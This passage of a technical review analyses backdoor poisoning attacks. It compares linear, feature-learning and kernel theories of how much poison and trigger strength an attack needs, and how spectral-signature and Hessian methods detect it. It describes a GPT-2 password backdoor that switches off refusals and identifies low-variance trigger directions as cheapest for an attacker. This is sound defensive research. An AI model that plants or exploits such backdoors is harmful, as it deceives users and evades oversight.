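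Granziol and Flynn also highlight the prediction that attack success increases in proportion to θ when θ is small, but most smooth curves are nearly straight over a short enough range. The prediction also depends on their use of random labels. With real classes, the poison must first overcome the model's correct answer, so the curve is S-shaped. For example, if a clean classifier has an accuracy of 97.7% (G = 4, with no sampling noise or penalty), the trigger strength is 10 and s² = 1, attack success starts at 2.3% without poison. It rises to 5.6% at θ = 0.001, 17% at 0.003, 60% at 0.01 and 91% at 0.03. The first few poisoned samples therefore have less effect than the ones that follow, even in a linear model.

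Comparing the curves for triggers of different strengths would be a better test. In the random-data model, attack success at small poison fractions θ depends almost entirely on θα², where α is the trigger strength. Doubling the strength should therefore give the same success at a quarter of the poison fraction. Under the θα⁴ law that Seddik and Seddik derive for feature learning, it should give the same success at a sixteenth. Granziol and Flynn varied both the poison fraction and the size of the trigger, but they compare only the general shape of the curves. Trigger size is also an imperfect substitute for strength, because a larger patch points in a different direction, and clean pictures may vary more along that direction.

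For small c and moderate poison, the ridge formula implies that a larger penalty tends to help the attack. Granziol and Flynn trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of weight decay, the usual counterpart of the ridge penalty. At normal learning rates and low poison fractions, reducing weight decay made the attack less successful, as the formula suggests. One might have expected the opposite, since penalising weights seems a natural way to suppress a backdoor.

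But weight decay has a different effect in such a network. Residual networks usually rescale their activations between layers, so shrinking the weights doesn't shrink the output as it does in ridge regression. Smaller weights mostly make each training step larger relative to the weights. Attack success in these experiments also depended on the learning rate, which doesn't appear in the ridge solution.

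### Whether the trigger is visible in the model

The linear theory also makes a prediction about detection. In ridge regression, the loss is most sensitive to input changes along β, and poison turns β towards the trigger. For deep networks, Granziol and Flynn calculated the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Its leading eigenvector gives the direction in which the loss curves most. In the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the trigger was visible in this eigenvector when the poison fraction was high. As the fraction fell, the trigger disappeared from the eigenvector well before the attack stopped working.

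Granziol found the same gap in 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. He attributes it to nonlinearity and argues that linear kernels produce no such gap. But the ridge formula for random data does produce one. At c = 0.013, α = 10 and θ = 0.001, the attack succeeds 79% of the time, while the trigger direction makes up only 0.6% of the squared length of β. A strong trigger can change the output with only a small weight, which is hard to detect among the random errors in the other weights. The gap alone is therefore not evidence against the linear theory, although its size might be.

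The evidence is much thinner for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Granziol and Flynn fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to comply with certain requests when they contained a password and refuse them otherwise. They then ranked the model's vocabulary by its weight in the leading eigenvector of the input Hessian. The five pieces of the password ranked between 30,000 and 49,000 in the clean model and between 57 and 97 in the poisoned one. The password clearly affected the eigenvector, but several other tokens had far larger weights. Granziol and Flynn give no curve of attack success against poison fraction for GPT-2, so the formula for attack success remains untested on transformers.

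### How far the claims go

In the abstract of the first version, from May 2025, Granziol and Flynn state that experiments show the theory "extends to modern convolutional and transformer networks". In that version's conclusion, they acknowledge that the analysis "does not theoretically extend to deep architectures", despite what they call strong experimental results. The statements are consistent, since the first concerns experiments and the second concerns proofs, but the abstract suggests more than similar curves and a visible trigger can support. The abstract of the third version mentions only linear models and trends on MNIST. Flynn and colleagues similarly leave "non-convex feature maps", which would include those of deep networks, for future work.

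None of these papers by Granziol, Flynn and their colleagues reports a scaling exponent fitted to a deep network, or an attack success rate calculated for one in advance. Measuring the exponent requires a budget curve that covers several poison fractions. The ResNet-18 experiment on CIFAR-10 used one poison fraction, so it gives only one point on that curve. The ImageNet runs varied the fraction and could give a rough exponent if the trigger sizes were converted into strengths.

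## The view that feature learning changes the law

Seddik and Seddik argue that feature learning changes the exponent of the budget curve from −1/2 to −1/4. If they are right, the linear theory becomes less accurate as the poison gets rarer. An auditor who relied on it would conclude that an attack with very little poison needs an implausibly strong trigger, when a much weaker one would be enough.

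Their paper appeared on 28 September 2026, and nobody seems to have published a reply by early October. Its evidence consists of an exact solution for one artificial neuron, simulations of that neuron, and a comparison of one network trained in two ways.

### A neuron with one curved feature

The training data form three Gaussian clusters with the same covariance matrix Σ.

| Cluster | Share of the training set | Centre | Label |
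|---|---|---|---|
| Source class | (1 − π)/2 | −μ | −1 |
| Target class | 1/2 | +μ | +1 |
| Poisoned samples | π/2 | −μ + αv | +1 |

The number π is the poisoned share of the source class, so π = 2θ. (Seddik and Seddik give the source class the label +1, which reverses the signs of the weights below.) The model is a linear classifier with one extra term,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The direction u defines one coordinate of the input, t = u·x, scaled to have variance 1 within each class. The weight β determines how strongly the output curves along t. With β = 0, the model is an ordinary linear classifier.

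Two numbers describe the geometry. S is the distance from each class centre to the midpoint between the classes, measured in standard deviations, with S² = μ·Σ⁻¹μ. A clean model has accuracy Φ(S), which is 93.3% for S = 1.5. S² equals G in the theory of Flynn and colleagues when there is no penalty and enough data. T converts the trigger's strength into standard deviations, with T² = v·Σ⁻¹v. If clean inputs have a standard deviation of 0.5 along v and vary independently in other directions, T is 2, and a trigger of strength α = 3 moves an input by A = αT = 6 standard deviations.

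In what Seddik and Seddik call the linear regime, u has no overlap with the trigger. Adding the trigger then leaves t unchanged, so t² has the same distribution in all three clusters and least squares gives β = 0. A random, frozen direction comes close to this in high dimensions. Its overlap with the trigger is typically T/√d for a d-dimensional input, or T/28 for a 784-pixel image.

In the feature-learning regime, u equals Σ⁻¹v/T. Along this direction the trigger moves t by the full A standard deviations, further than along any other direction with the same scaling.

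In both regimes u is set before the fitting starts, so the output is linear in the fitted parameters (w, β and c), which is why an exact solution exists. The solution also assumes unlimited training data, so it leaves out the sampling noise that causes several effects in ridge regression.

### Why the poison switches the curvature on

Suppose the trigger is unrelated to the class difference, meaning μ·Σ⁻¹v = 0. Then t averages 0 and t² averages 1 in both clean classes. Since t² doesn't help tell the classes apart, a model trained on clean data has β = 0.

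In the poisoned samples, t is close to A, so t² is close to A², and the linear part of the model gets their labels wrong. A large t² now indicates the label +1, so least squares fits a positive β, and the t² term becomes a detector for the poison's trigger.

The size of the detector follows from the one-coordinate calculation for ridge regression, where the shift in the output was r · θα²/(θα² + s²) without a penalty. The relevant feature is now q = (t² − 1)/2. In clean data it has mean zero and variance 1/2, and on a poisoned sample it is about A²/2. Putting A²/2 in place of α and 1/2 in place of s² gives

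shift = r · πA⁴/(πA⁴ + 4).

The same substitution for the linear weight, where a poisoned sample's feature value is A and the clean variance is 1, gives

shift = r · πA²/(πA² + 2).

In both cases r = (1 + 2S²)/(1 + S²) is the gap between the false label and the clean model's answer. The trigger's size enters each formula twice because least squares sets the weight in proportion to the feature's value on the poisoned samples, and a triggered test input multiplies that weight by the same value. This gives A × A for a linear feature and A² × A² for a squared one.

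This shortcut treats each weight as if it acted alone. Seddik and Seddik solve for all the weights together and find that, for small π, the two effects add. Apart from a small term that doesn't depend on the trigger, the attack success rate rises in proportion to π(A⁴ + 2A²). The A⁴ term comes from the detector and exceeds the linear part, 2A², only when A is above √2. Curvature therefore makes little difference to triggers shorter than about 1.4 standard deviations, and feature learning helps the attacker mainly when triggers are strong.

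The detector responds to t², so it fires when t is very negative as well as when it is very positive. Subtracting the trigger from a picture should therefore work almost as well as adding it, whereas in a linear model subtracting it pushes the output away from the target class. This difference would be easy to check in a trained network, although a network could also learn a one-sided detector, which would not respond to a subtracted trigger.

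### The two budget curves

For small π and large A, the attack success rate in both regimes approaches

Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · F),

where F is the fraction πA²/(πA² + 2) for the linear model and πA⁴/(πA⁴ + 4) for the feature learner. With no poison, F is zero and the attack succeeds only as often as the clean model makes a mistake.

For S = 1.5, a 90% success rate requires F = 0.759, so πA² = 6.29 in the linear model and πA⁴ = 12.57 in the feature learner. Solving for α gives the budget curves, which are α ∝ π^(−1/2) for the linear model and α ∝ π^(−1/4) for the feature learner. With T = 1, the required strengths are as follows.

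| π | Linear model | Feature learner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.001 | 79 | 10.6 | 7.5 |
| 0.0001 | 251 | 18.8 | 13.3 |

The ratio grows as π^(−1/4) and passes ten when π is about 0.0003. In Seddik and Seddik's model, an audit based on the linear theory would overestimate the trigger an attacker needs by this factor.

The feature learner's figures are somewhat too low at the larger poison fractions because they come from the limit of very small π. At π = 0.01 and α = 6, the exact solution gives a success rate of only about 80%, and reaching 90% takes a strength of about 7.7. The limit ignores variation among triggered inputs. If t typically ranges from 5 to 7, t² ranges from 25 to 49, so the detector responds much more strongly to some triggered inputs than to others. At π = 0.0001, the exact requirement is about 19.4, close to the value in the table. The linear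 figures hardly change.

### A common ceiling

When poison is rare, the success rate in either regime can't exceed about Φ((1 + S²)/S), however strong the trigger is. With a trigger of unlimited strength, the model fits the false labels and gives triggered inputs an average output of +1. The output still varies with the input's position along the class direction, with a standard deviation of S/(1 + S²), so some triggered inputs stay on the source side. The limit is 98.5% for S = 1.5 and at least 97.7% for every S.

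So feature learning lets the attacker get near the same ceiling with a weaker trigger, but it doesn't make a perfect attack possible where a linear model would resist it. The ceiling is well above the 84% in the ridge example with c = 0.5 because this model has no sampling noise.

Clean accuracy, averaged over the two classes, is the same in both regimes to first order in π. Seddik and Seddik's proof shows that poisoning lowers accuracy on the source class and raises it on the target class by equal first-order amounts, each about 0.28 percentage points for S = 1.5 and π = 0.01. Their conclusion that the attack leaves "no first-order signature for a defender to detect" therefore holds only for the average. A defender who checked the classes separately could in principle see the changes, but would need a very large test set and a clean model for comparison.

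### Partly learned features

A real network may learn a feature that overlaps with the trigger only partly. Let h be the distance that a trigger of unit strength moves t. It ranges from 0 in the linear regime to T in the feature-learning regime. The part of the trigger along u then drives the detector, and the rest acts through the ordinary linear weights. Seddik and Seddik combine the two in

E = πα⁴h⁴ + 2πα²(T² − h²),

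with E/(E + 4) as the fraction F in the formula for attack success. This is exact at both ends in the limit of rare poison. In between, the strength it predicts is within 10 to 30% of the exact value.

The detector dominates when h is above roughly Tπ^(1/4), because it then requires less strength than the linear weights do. The required strengths are of order 1/(hπ^(1/4)) for the detector and 1/(Tπ^(1/2)) for the linear weights. The crossover is at 32% of full overlap when π = 0.01 and at 10% when π = 0.0001, so when poison is rarer, even an imperfectly learned feature becomes useful to the attacker.

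With S = 1.5, T = 1, π = 0.0001 and a target of 90%, as before, the attacker needs a strength of about 19 when the overlap is full. At half of full overlap, the approximate formula gives 37, still far below the linear model's 251. At the crossover, where the overlap is a tenth of full, it gives about 164. The attacker's advantage declines gradually as the overlap shrinks, so the argument doesn't require a network to find the trigger direction exactly.

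### Does training find the trigger direction?

Seddik and Seddik impose the learned direction, which is the central weakness of the argument. They define the feature-learning regime by setting u to Σ⁻¹v/T, which they compute from the trigger. The poison determines β, but the main theorems do not show that training would turn u towards the trigger.

An appendix partly fills this gap with an experiment in which u was trained together with the other parameters, at S = 1.5 and π = 0.1, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. The learned direction had 95% of the maximal overlap when the trigger was 4 standard deviations long, and 64% when it was 16 long. A separate minimisation of the loss gave the same directions. The attack success rate was within 0.03 of the highest any direction could have given, even though training minimised only ordinary prediction error.

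These runs show that training favors the detector once the poison is clearly detectable. They are less informative about the small poison fractions for which the new law matters most. At π = 0.1 the crossover lies at 56% of full overlap, so the result of 64% is only just on the detector's side, although Seddik and Seddik describe the learned direction as lying well inside that region. Rarer poison requires stronger triggers, and overlap fell as the trigger got stronger. The crossover also falls as poison gets rarer, and runs at a single π can't show whether it falls faster than the overlap.

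The runs also used the population loss, which amounts to training on unlimited data. A network trained on 10,000 pictures with π = 0.01 would have to find one direction among hundreds from about 50 poisoned samples. Seddik and Seddik leave finite-sample training, trained feature directions and general activation functions for future work.

Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, analyse a network that must learn to detect the trigger. Its first layer starts from small random weights of size σ₀ and is trained by gradient descent, while the second layer stays fixed. The activation function is cubic for small inputs and linear for large ones. The trigger replaces one patch of the input, and its length corresponds to the strength α.

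Let g be the overlap between a neuron's weights and the trigger. Early in training, and without noise in the data, it grows according to

dg/dt ≈ θα²g².

The factor g² is the slope of the cubic activation, so a neuron that already overlaps with the trigger learns it faster. The overlap starts at about σ₀α, and solving the equation shows that it becomes large after a time of about 1/(θσ₀α³), ignoring constants.

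Li and Liu also calculate when the network learns the trigger before the real classes. In their data, each class is recognisable by one of K patterns, and each pattern appears in only 1/K of the samples. The network learns the trigger first when the ratio of the trigger's length to a class pattern's length, cubed, is well above 1/(θK). With ten patterns and θ = 0.01, the trigger must be well over twice as long as a class pattern.

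If training lasts for a fixed time, this calculation implies a required strength of α ∝ θ^(−1/3). Repeating the least-squares argument with a cubic feature would give θ^(−1/6) instead, since the shift would depend on θα⁶. For a squared activation, the equation becomes dg/dt ≈ θα²g, so the overlap grows exponentially at a rate of θα². A fixed training time then requires α ∝ θ^(−1/2), apart from a logarithm, which is the linear law even though the network is learning its features.

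These last two exponents come from extending the published calculations, and Li and Liu estimate a learning time, whereas a budget curve would need an attack success rate. Still, the two exponents make it unlikely that −1/4 is a general exponent for feature learning. It applies when a squared feature already points at the trigger and the fit runs to completion. Whether a fixed nonlinear model would give the same exponent is a separate question.

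### Simulations with the statistics of real images

Seddik and Seddik tested the budget curves on a synthetic Gaussian mixture and on three pairs of image classes: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For each pair they measured the class means and the shared covariance, then drew 10,000 training points from Gaussian distributions with those parameters. They poisoned a share π of the source class, fitted the neuron by least squares, and searched for the trigger strength that gave a success rate of 60% or 90% on 5,000 new points.

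For all four datasets, the simulated neurons followed the exact theory closely, with fitted slopes of about −1/4 in the feature-learning regime and −1/2 in the linear one. But the "practice" points in the plots come from models trained on Gaussian samples, not on images. The match confirms that the algebra is right and that 10,000 samples are close enough to unlimited data, but it doesn't show how the neuron would behave on real images.

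Heavier tails than the assumed Gaussian would matter little. They make t² vary more in clean data, which weakens the detector, but for a kurtosis of 9 (a Gaussian has 3), the required strength rises only by a factor of about 1.4 and the exponent stays the same. A difference in covariance between the two classes could matter more, because t² would then already help to tell the classes apart and β would not start from zero. Seddik and Seddik use one pooled covariance for both classes, so their simulations can't include this case.

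The poison fractions also cover a limited range, from 0.01 to 0.36, over which an exponent of −1/4 changes the required strength by a factor of only 2.4. The upper end of this range is far from the limit in which that exponent holds. For S = 1.5 and a target of 90%, the exact solution requires A = 7.7 at π = 0.01 and A = 4.2 at π = 0.36, an average exponent of −0.17. For a target of 60%, the average is −0.35. Whether a fitted slope in this range is near −1/4 therefore depends on the target as well as on the law.

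At a poison fraction of π = 0.36, the linear model even needs the weaker trigger, about 3.6 standard deviations for a 90% success rate. Least squares adds curvature because curvature lowers the squared error, but at high poison fractions the added curvature no longer helps the attack.

Seddik and Seddik also report success rates at fixed trigger strengths. Each pair below gives the feature learner's rate and then the linear model's, for π = 0.01.

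| Data | Clean accuracy | Attack success, α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.30 / 0.14 | 0.70 / 0.33 |
| MNIST | 0.97 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.15 | 0.99 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.95 / 0.07 | 0.99 / 0.10 | 0.99 / 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.53 / 0.33 | 0.97 / 0.28 | 0.99 / 0.42 |

The paper highlights the MNIST result at α = 1, where the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without. In the theory, both models have a clean accuracy of Φ(S), which the poison barely changes, but on MNIST their clean accuracies were 0.97 and 0.85. The models therefore differed in something besides their response to the trigger, so that response may not explain the whole gap in attack success.

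According to the theory's formulas, the feature learner would need a T of at least 7 to reach a success rate of 97% at α = 1, while the linear model's results fit a T of about 2. But T depends only on the data and the trigger, which should have been the same for both models. Part of the gap between 97% and 15% must therefore have another cause, which the paper doesn't identify.

The synthetic data give a fairer comparison because the clean accuracies match. On these data, the feature learner had no advantage at α = 1 and roughly doubled the success rate at α = 3 and α = 5. These results still don't fit a single T, since the feature learner's suggest about 1 and the linear model's about 1.6, although in this case the mismatch favours the linear model.

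### Which trigger directions are cheap

In both regimes the required strength is proportional to 1/T. Under Seddik and Seddik's definition of T, if v is an eigenvector of Σ with variance s², then T² = v·Σ⁻¹v = 1/s², so the required strength is proportional to s. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, a trigger needs only a tenth of the strength. This contradicts their conclusion that a trigger "along a direction of large within-class variance is cheaper".

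The corrected version agrees with the preference for low-variance directions that Flynn and colleagues found in their theory and in a ResNet-18. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) reached the same conclusion without assuming a linear model. They bounded a poisoned model's error on clean and triggered inputs in terms of the distribution of the clean data and how well the model can learn. They found that the best direction for a trigger of a given length is the one in which the density of clean data falls off fastest. For Gaussian data, that is the direction of least variance. If the clean data don't vary in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger along it can succeed, as in ridge regression without a penalty.

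So the preference for low-variance directions doesn't distinguish the two views. A ResNet-18 that shows it could be following either scaling law.

The error affects how to read the simulations. Seddik and Seddik placed the trigger along the direction of greatest variance, to represent an attacker who wants to hide it. A trigger may well be harder to notice there, but by their own formula that direction also requires the strongest trigger. Their budget curves therefore overstate the strength that an attacker free to choose the direction would need. They overstate it by the same factor in both regimes, so the exponents and the ratio between the regimes don't change.

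### One network trained in both regimes

The most direct evidence for this view comes from comparing the same network trained in the feature-learning and lazy regimes. Seddik and Seddik report that the feature-learning version needed a smaller trigger, and conclude that the separation "is not specific to the quadratic neuron".

The comparison addresses the right question, since it changes how much the features move and keeps the architecture the same. But neither the main text nor the appendix specifies the architecture, the training procedure or how Seddik and Seddik made the network lazy. Without these details, others can't repeat the experiment or judge how much the lazy network's features moved.

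A smaller trigger is also weaker evidence for this view than a different exponent. The lazy image networks that Chizat and colleagues trained fitted even their training pictures poorly. Such a network may also fit the poisoned samples poorly, and would then need a stronger trigger whatever the scaling law, which would shift its budget curve upwards without changing the slope. An experiment could rule this out by showing that the two versions fit the poisoned samples equally well, or that the gap between their budget curves widens in proportion to π^(−1/4) as the poison gets rarer.

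## The view that the linear theory holds on the features a network has learned

A third view is that deep networks learn their features, and that the ridge formulas go wrong only because we measure the trigger in raw pixels. On this view, the same formulas would describe the backdoor if we measured the trigger and the clean data in the features that the network ends up with.

Nobody seems to have published this claim in full, although several authors hold parts of it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) argue in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that training enlarges the trigger's effect on a network's internal features. Granziol supports his kernel formula with evidence from the features of a trained, poisoned network, and in an appendix builds the kernel directly from distances between learned features. Seddik and Seddik give an exact example, a neuron that fits its remaining weights by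 least squares once it has its feature direction.

### The ridge formula in learned features

Let φ(x) be the activations of some layer after training. The trigger moves them from φ(x) to φ(x + αv). Let a be the length of the average movement over source pictures, and let s_φ² be the variance of clean pictures' features along the same direction. The one-coordinate formula becomes

shift = r · θa²/(θa² + s_φ² + λ).

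Without a penalty, only the trigger's size in clean standard deviations, a/s_φ, matters. The poison fraction needed for a given shift falls with the square of this ratio.

| Trigger size a/s_φ | θ for a shift of half of r | θ for a shift of 90% of r |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |
| 40 | 0.0006 | 0.0056 |

If a trigger measures ten standard deviations of the clean data in pixels, and training enlarges it to forty in the learned features, the attacker needs a sixteenth as much poison. Multiplying all the features by four would enlarge the clean variation equally, so it would only make the penalty matter less.

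A nonlinear layer also moves some pictures further than others. If the movement along the average direction has variance τ², the denominator gains a term θτ², and even an unlimited trigger can't close the whole gap. If τ is half of a, the shift levels off at 80% of r.

The exponent of the budget curve depends on how a changes with the trigger strength α and the poison fraction θ, which the formula doesn't specify. If a is proportional to α, the required strength still scales as θ^(−1/2), and learning changes only the constant. If a grows as α², as in the quadratic neuron, the exponent is −1/4. But a network may enlarge the trigger less when fewer samples are poisoned. If the enlargement a/α grows as θ^(1/4), the exponent becomes −3/4, which is steeper than in the linear theory. Feature learning could therefore make rare poison either more or less effective than ridge regression predicts.

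### Why the last layer obeys the formula

Part of this view is true almost by definition. If a network trains by squared error with a penalty λ on its last layer's weights β, and training continues until the gradient is zero, then the derivative with respect to β is also zero. So β is the ridge solution for the final features, however the network learned them. For the same reason, a last layer trained with the usual classification loss performs logistic regression on the final features.

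The random matrix results don't follow from this, because Granziol and Flynn calculate the noise in the output by assuming that the features are independent random numbers. A trained network has adjusted its features to the same samples and labels that the last layer then fits. Its training samples may be much better separated than new ones, so the noise term c/(1 − c) need not apply, even if we count only the last layer's features. Without a value for the noise, the formula gives an average shift but no attack success rate.

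### Spectral signatures

The best-known evidence that learned features enlarge the trigger comes from a method for finding poisoned samples. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures with a trigger to the 5,000 training pictures of a CIFAR-10 class and trained a ResNet. For each label, they took the activations of a late layer, subtracted the average and found the direction in which the activations varied most. They then removed the pictures that lay furthest out along this direction and retrained the network.

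In one run with 250 poisoned pictures, the method cut the attack success rate from 99.3% to 1.1%, close to the 1.0% for a network trained on clean data. It failed on raw pixels, where ordinary variation between pictures hid the trigger. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective, which favours features that respond to the trigger because the trigger is a strong indicator of the label.

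The method also worked better against stronger backdoors. With 250 poisoned pictures, it missed 57 in a run where the attack success rate was 74% and 24 in a run where it was 83%. In ResNet runs with a success rate above 95%, it never missed more than five. We would expect this from the ridge formula, because a larger a/s_φ makes the attack stronger and the poisoned samples easier to separate.

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the method must work. Let ε be the poisoned share of one label, D the distance between the average features of its poisoned and clean pictures, and σ² an upper bound on the variance in any direction. The condition is

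εD²/σ² ≥ 6.

This resembles θa²/s_φ² in the ridge formula, but the distance D is measured from clean pictures of the target class, while a is the distance from source pictures without the trigger.

The statistics that Tran and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of D. Pictures of planes with the trigger and the label "bird" moved the average features of the bird class by 6.2. If they made up 500 of the class's 5,500 pictures, which fits the other figures, their average was about 68 from the clean birds' average. That is four times the standard deviation of the clean birds in the direction where they varied most. The same calculation gives 5.6 standard deviations for cars labelled as cats. The values of εD²/σ² are about 1.5 for the planes and 2.9 for the cars. Tran and colleagues saw a clear separation even at these values, so their condition is stricter than necessary.

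Later work relies on these signatures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of computer code. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) gives an explanation similar to the original one, that poisoned samples become more aligned with one another as the model learns to associate the trigger with its label.

But a backdoor doesn't have to leave such a signature. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports an attack for which the method found none of the poisoned pictures in most pairs of classes, even though the defender knew which class to search. Tran and colleagues also compared trained features only with pixels, so their experiments show that the trigger stands out more in a trained network, but not how much of this is due to training. The experiments also don't show whether the ridge formula gives the right attack success rate.

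### When triggered pictures merge with the target class

In the last hidden layer of Granziol's CIFAR-10 network, trained with θ = 0.01, the trigger moved pictures most of the way to the target class. It reduced the distance between the average features of each of the nine other classes and those of the target class from 5.1–6.2 to 1.1–1.8. The spread of triggered pictures was also only 0.4 to 0.9 times that of clean ones.

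This is strong evidence that the network's features respond to the trigger, but it creates a problem for the ridge formula. If the last layer is fitted only to clean data, its weights point along the line between the source and target averages, and its output is −1 at the source average and +1 at the target average, then a triggered picture whose distance from the target average is a quarter of the distance between the classes gets an output of at least +0.5. The attack has therefore succeeded before the last layer learns anything from the poison. The gap r is at most 0.5, and the formula describes a shift that isn't needed for the attack to succeed.

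The measurements also conflict with Granziol's assumption that clean samples have a negligible effect on triggered inputs. In the final features, triggered pictures lie among the clean pictures of the target class.

Granziol uses the kernel exp(−distance²/2ℓ²). With a length scale ℓ of 5, the measured averages and spreads for birds imply a typical kernel value of about 0.95 between two triggered birds and 0.87 between a triggered bird and a clean picture of the target class. With ℓ = 2, the values are about 0.74 and 0.40. Clean pictures of the target class also outnumber the poisoned ones by about ten to one, so their effect isn't negligible. They help the attack, but the formula attributes it entirely to the poisoned samples. Granziol acknowledges that he didn't quantify how deviations from his assumptions affect the results.

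The ridge formula is exact at the last layer but may explain little there, so an earlier layer may be a better place to apply it. Tran and colleagues got their best results one step before the last residual block, where the poisoned pictures still formed a separate group. The trigger has its own direction there, so the formula could explain more. But it would only be approximate, because the layers above are nonlinear and don't have to fit the poison as ridge regression would.

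### The tangent kernel during and after training

The last layer's features don't capture what the other layers can still learn. The neural tangent kernel includes all the weights, so one could instead use that kernel, measured after training, in kernel ridge regression.

A small change in the weights can alter this kernel considerably. If the two-layer network from the first section has a squared activation, the slope σ′(z) is proportional to z. With 784 inputs and random initial weights, about 0.13% of the weights' squared length lies along the trigger. If training raises this share to 1%, the part of the kernel that links two triggered pictures through the trigger becomes nearly eight times as large. Training on a poisoned sample would then change the network's output on a triggered test picture much faster than it would under the initial kernel.

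To see when the final kernel is the right one, we can follow the output during training. For squared error and very small steps, the output at an input x changes at a rate proportional to

(1/n) Σᵢ K_t(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f_t(xᵢ)),

where K_t is the kernel at time t. This holds for any differentiable network, lazy or not. The final output adds up these changes, each calculated with the kernel of that moment. The final kernel can therefore replace all the earlier ones only if the kernel settles before the network fits most of the false labels, or if it afterwards changes only in overall size. If the network learns the backdoor while its features are still changing, the final kernel may describe the finished network well but misrepresent how the poison got there.

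A good fit with the final kernel would also be weak evidence, because training has already changed that kernel to fit the false labels. Regression with it could reproduce the backdoor even if the theory could not predict the kernel.

### The features depend on the poison

The main objection to the view as a whole is that it may explain a backdoor after training but can't predict one without a separate theory of how features change. The quantities a and s_φ depend on θ, α and v, because the poison helps shape the features. To measure a and s_φ, someone must first train the poisoned network, and by then it is easier to measure the attack success rate directly.

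Defenders of this view could reply that an explanation can still be tested. If the ridge formula holds at some layer, networks with different triggers and poison fractions but the same value of θa²/(s_φ² + λ) should show the same shift, measured as a share of r. None of the works discussed here reports such a comparison. The theory can also make predictions in advance when the change in the features is simple enough to calculate or when the features hardly change.

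### One large gradient step

In 2022, Ba and colleagues analysed the simplest calculable change, a single gradient step on the first layer of a two-layer network with random weights. They then fit the second layer by ridge regression and let the numbers of samples, inputs and neurons grow together. After a small step, the network can't beat the best linear model on the raw inputs, but after a large enough step it can for some targets. Seddik and Seddik call their neuron "the poisoning analogue" of such models.

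The problem is tractable because one step moves all the neurons in nearly the same direction. If the output starts at zero, the step changes neuron j's weights by an amount proportional to

bⱼ · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ.

Replacing the slope σ′ with its average gives the leading part. Apart from the sign bⱼ, this part is the same for every neuron and points along

g = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ.

Learning has added one direction to otherwise random features. For two equal classes centred at ±μ, with the poison taken from the class at −μ, this direction is

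g = (1 − 2θ)μ + θαv + noise.

If the inputs have unit variance, the noise has length about √c, where c is the number of inputs divided by the number of samples. The poison therefore turns the learned direction towards the trigger, but only in proportion to θα.

The trigger moves an input along g by θα²/‖g‖ clean standard deviations. For θ = 0.01, α = 10, c = 0.5 and a class centre of length 1, this is about 0.8, compared with ten in the raw inputs. The new feature mostly distinguishes the real classes, so the trigger shifts it far less than it shifts the trigger's own pixels.

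This is too little to produce the −1/4 law. In our example, g's overlap with the trigger is about 8% of the maximum. Under Seddik and Seddik's rule for partly learned features, the overlap must reach roughly 38% at this poison fraction before a quadratic detector becomes the attacker's better option. (Their rule assumes a feature unrelated to the class difference, so the comparison is rough.) With θ = 0.0001 and a trigger of strength 100, the overlap is 0.8% and the threshold is 12%. Along the linear budget curve, the overlap falls faster than the threshold as poison gets rarer, so one step should leave the exponent at −1/2.

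More training steps could change this. The variation in σ′ that the average leaves out pushes each neuron towards the trigger, in proportion to θα² and to the neuron's current overlap with the trigger. With random weights and 784 inputs, that overlap typically starts at about 1/28, so the push is weak at first, but it compounds over later steps.

A full poisoning calculation in this model would require the direction g and the averages and covariances of the new features for clean source, clean target and poisoned samples. It would then have to solve the ridge problem for the second layer, including its noise. The calculation also depends on whether both stages use the same data. Using fresh samples for the second stage simplifies the mathematics because the features are independent of the new noise, but in ordinary training the same poisoned samples shape both the features and the last layer.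 No such calculation for backdoors seems to have appeared yet.

### Poisoning on pretrained features

The objection is much weaker when a developer takes a network trained on other data, freezes it and fits only a new last layer. The poison in the new data can't change the features, so a and s_φ can be measured before the last layer is fitted. The ridge formula then applies as it does to any fixed features, as long as the earlier training data were clean. Differences in how far the trigger moves individual pictures still matter, but they can be measured too.

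*Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (Lu, 2025) covers poisoning of models built on pretrained feature extractors, including joint work with Yang, Kamath and Yu from 2024. Lu found that a drastic difference between the original and the new data can make these models much more vulnerable. The attacks lower general accuracy rather than install a backdoor, so the result supports the learned-feature view only indirectly.

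The ridge formula suggests one reason why backdoors might behave similarly. Features trained on ordinary photographs may separate the classes of a medical dataset poorly, which would make the correct answer weaker and easier for the trigger to override. When poison is rare and the trigger is equally strong in training and testing, the poison fraction needed for 50% success is proportional to G/(1 + G), where G measures how well the features separate the classes. If G falls from 4 to 1 and nothing else changes, the required fraction falls by 37.5%. The new data might also vary less along the trigger's direction, which would reduce the required fraction further.

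Lu also found neural networks significantly more robust than linear models to attacks on general accuracy. Seddik and Seddik conclude that feature learning makes networks more vulnerable to backdoors. These findings are compatible because a backdoor needs only a feature that detects the trigger, while an attack on general accuracy has to disrupt features that many clean samples support.

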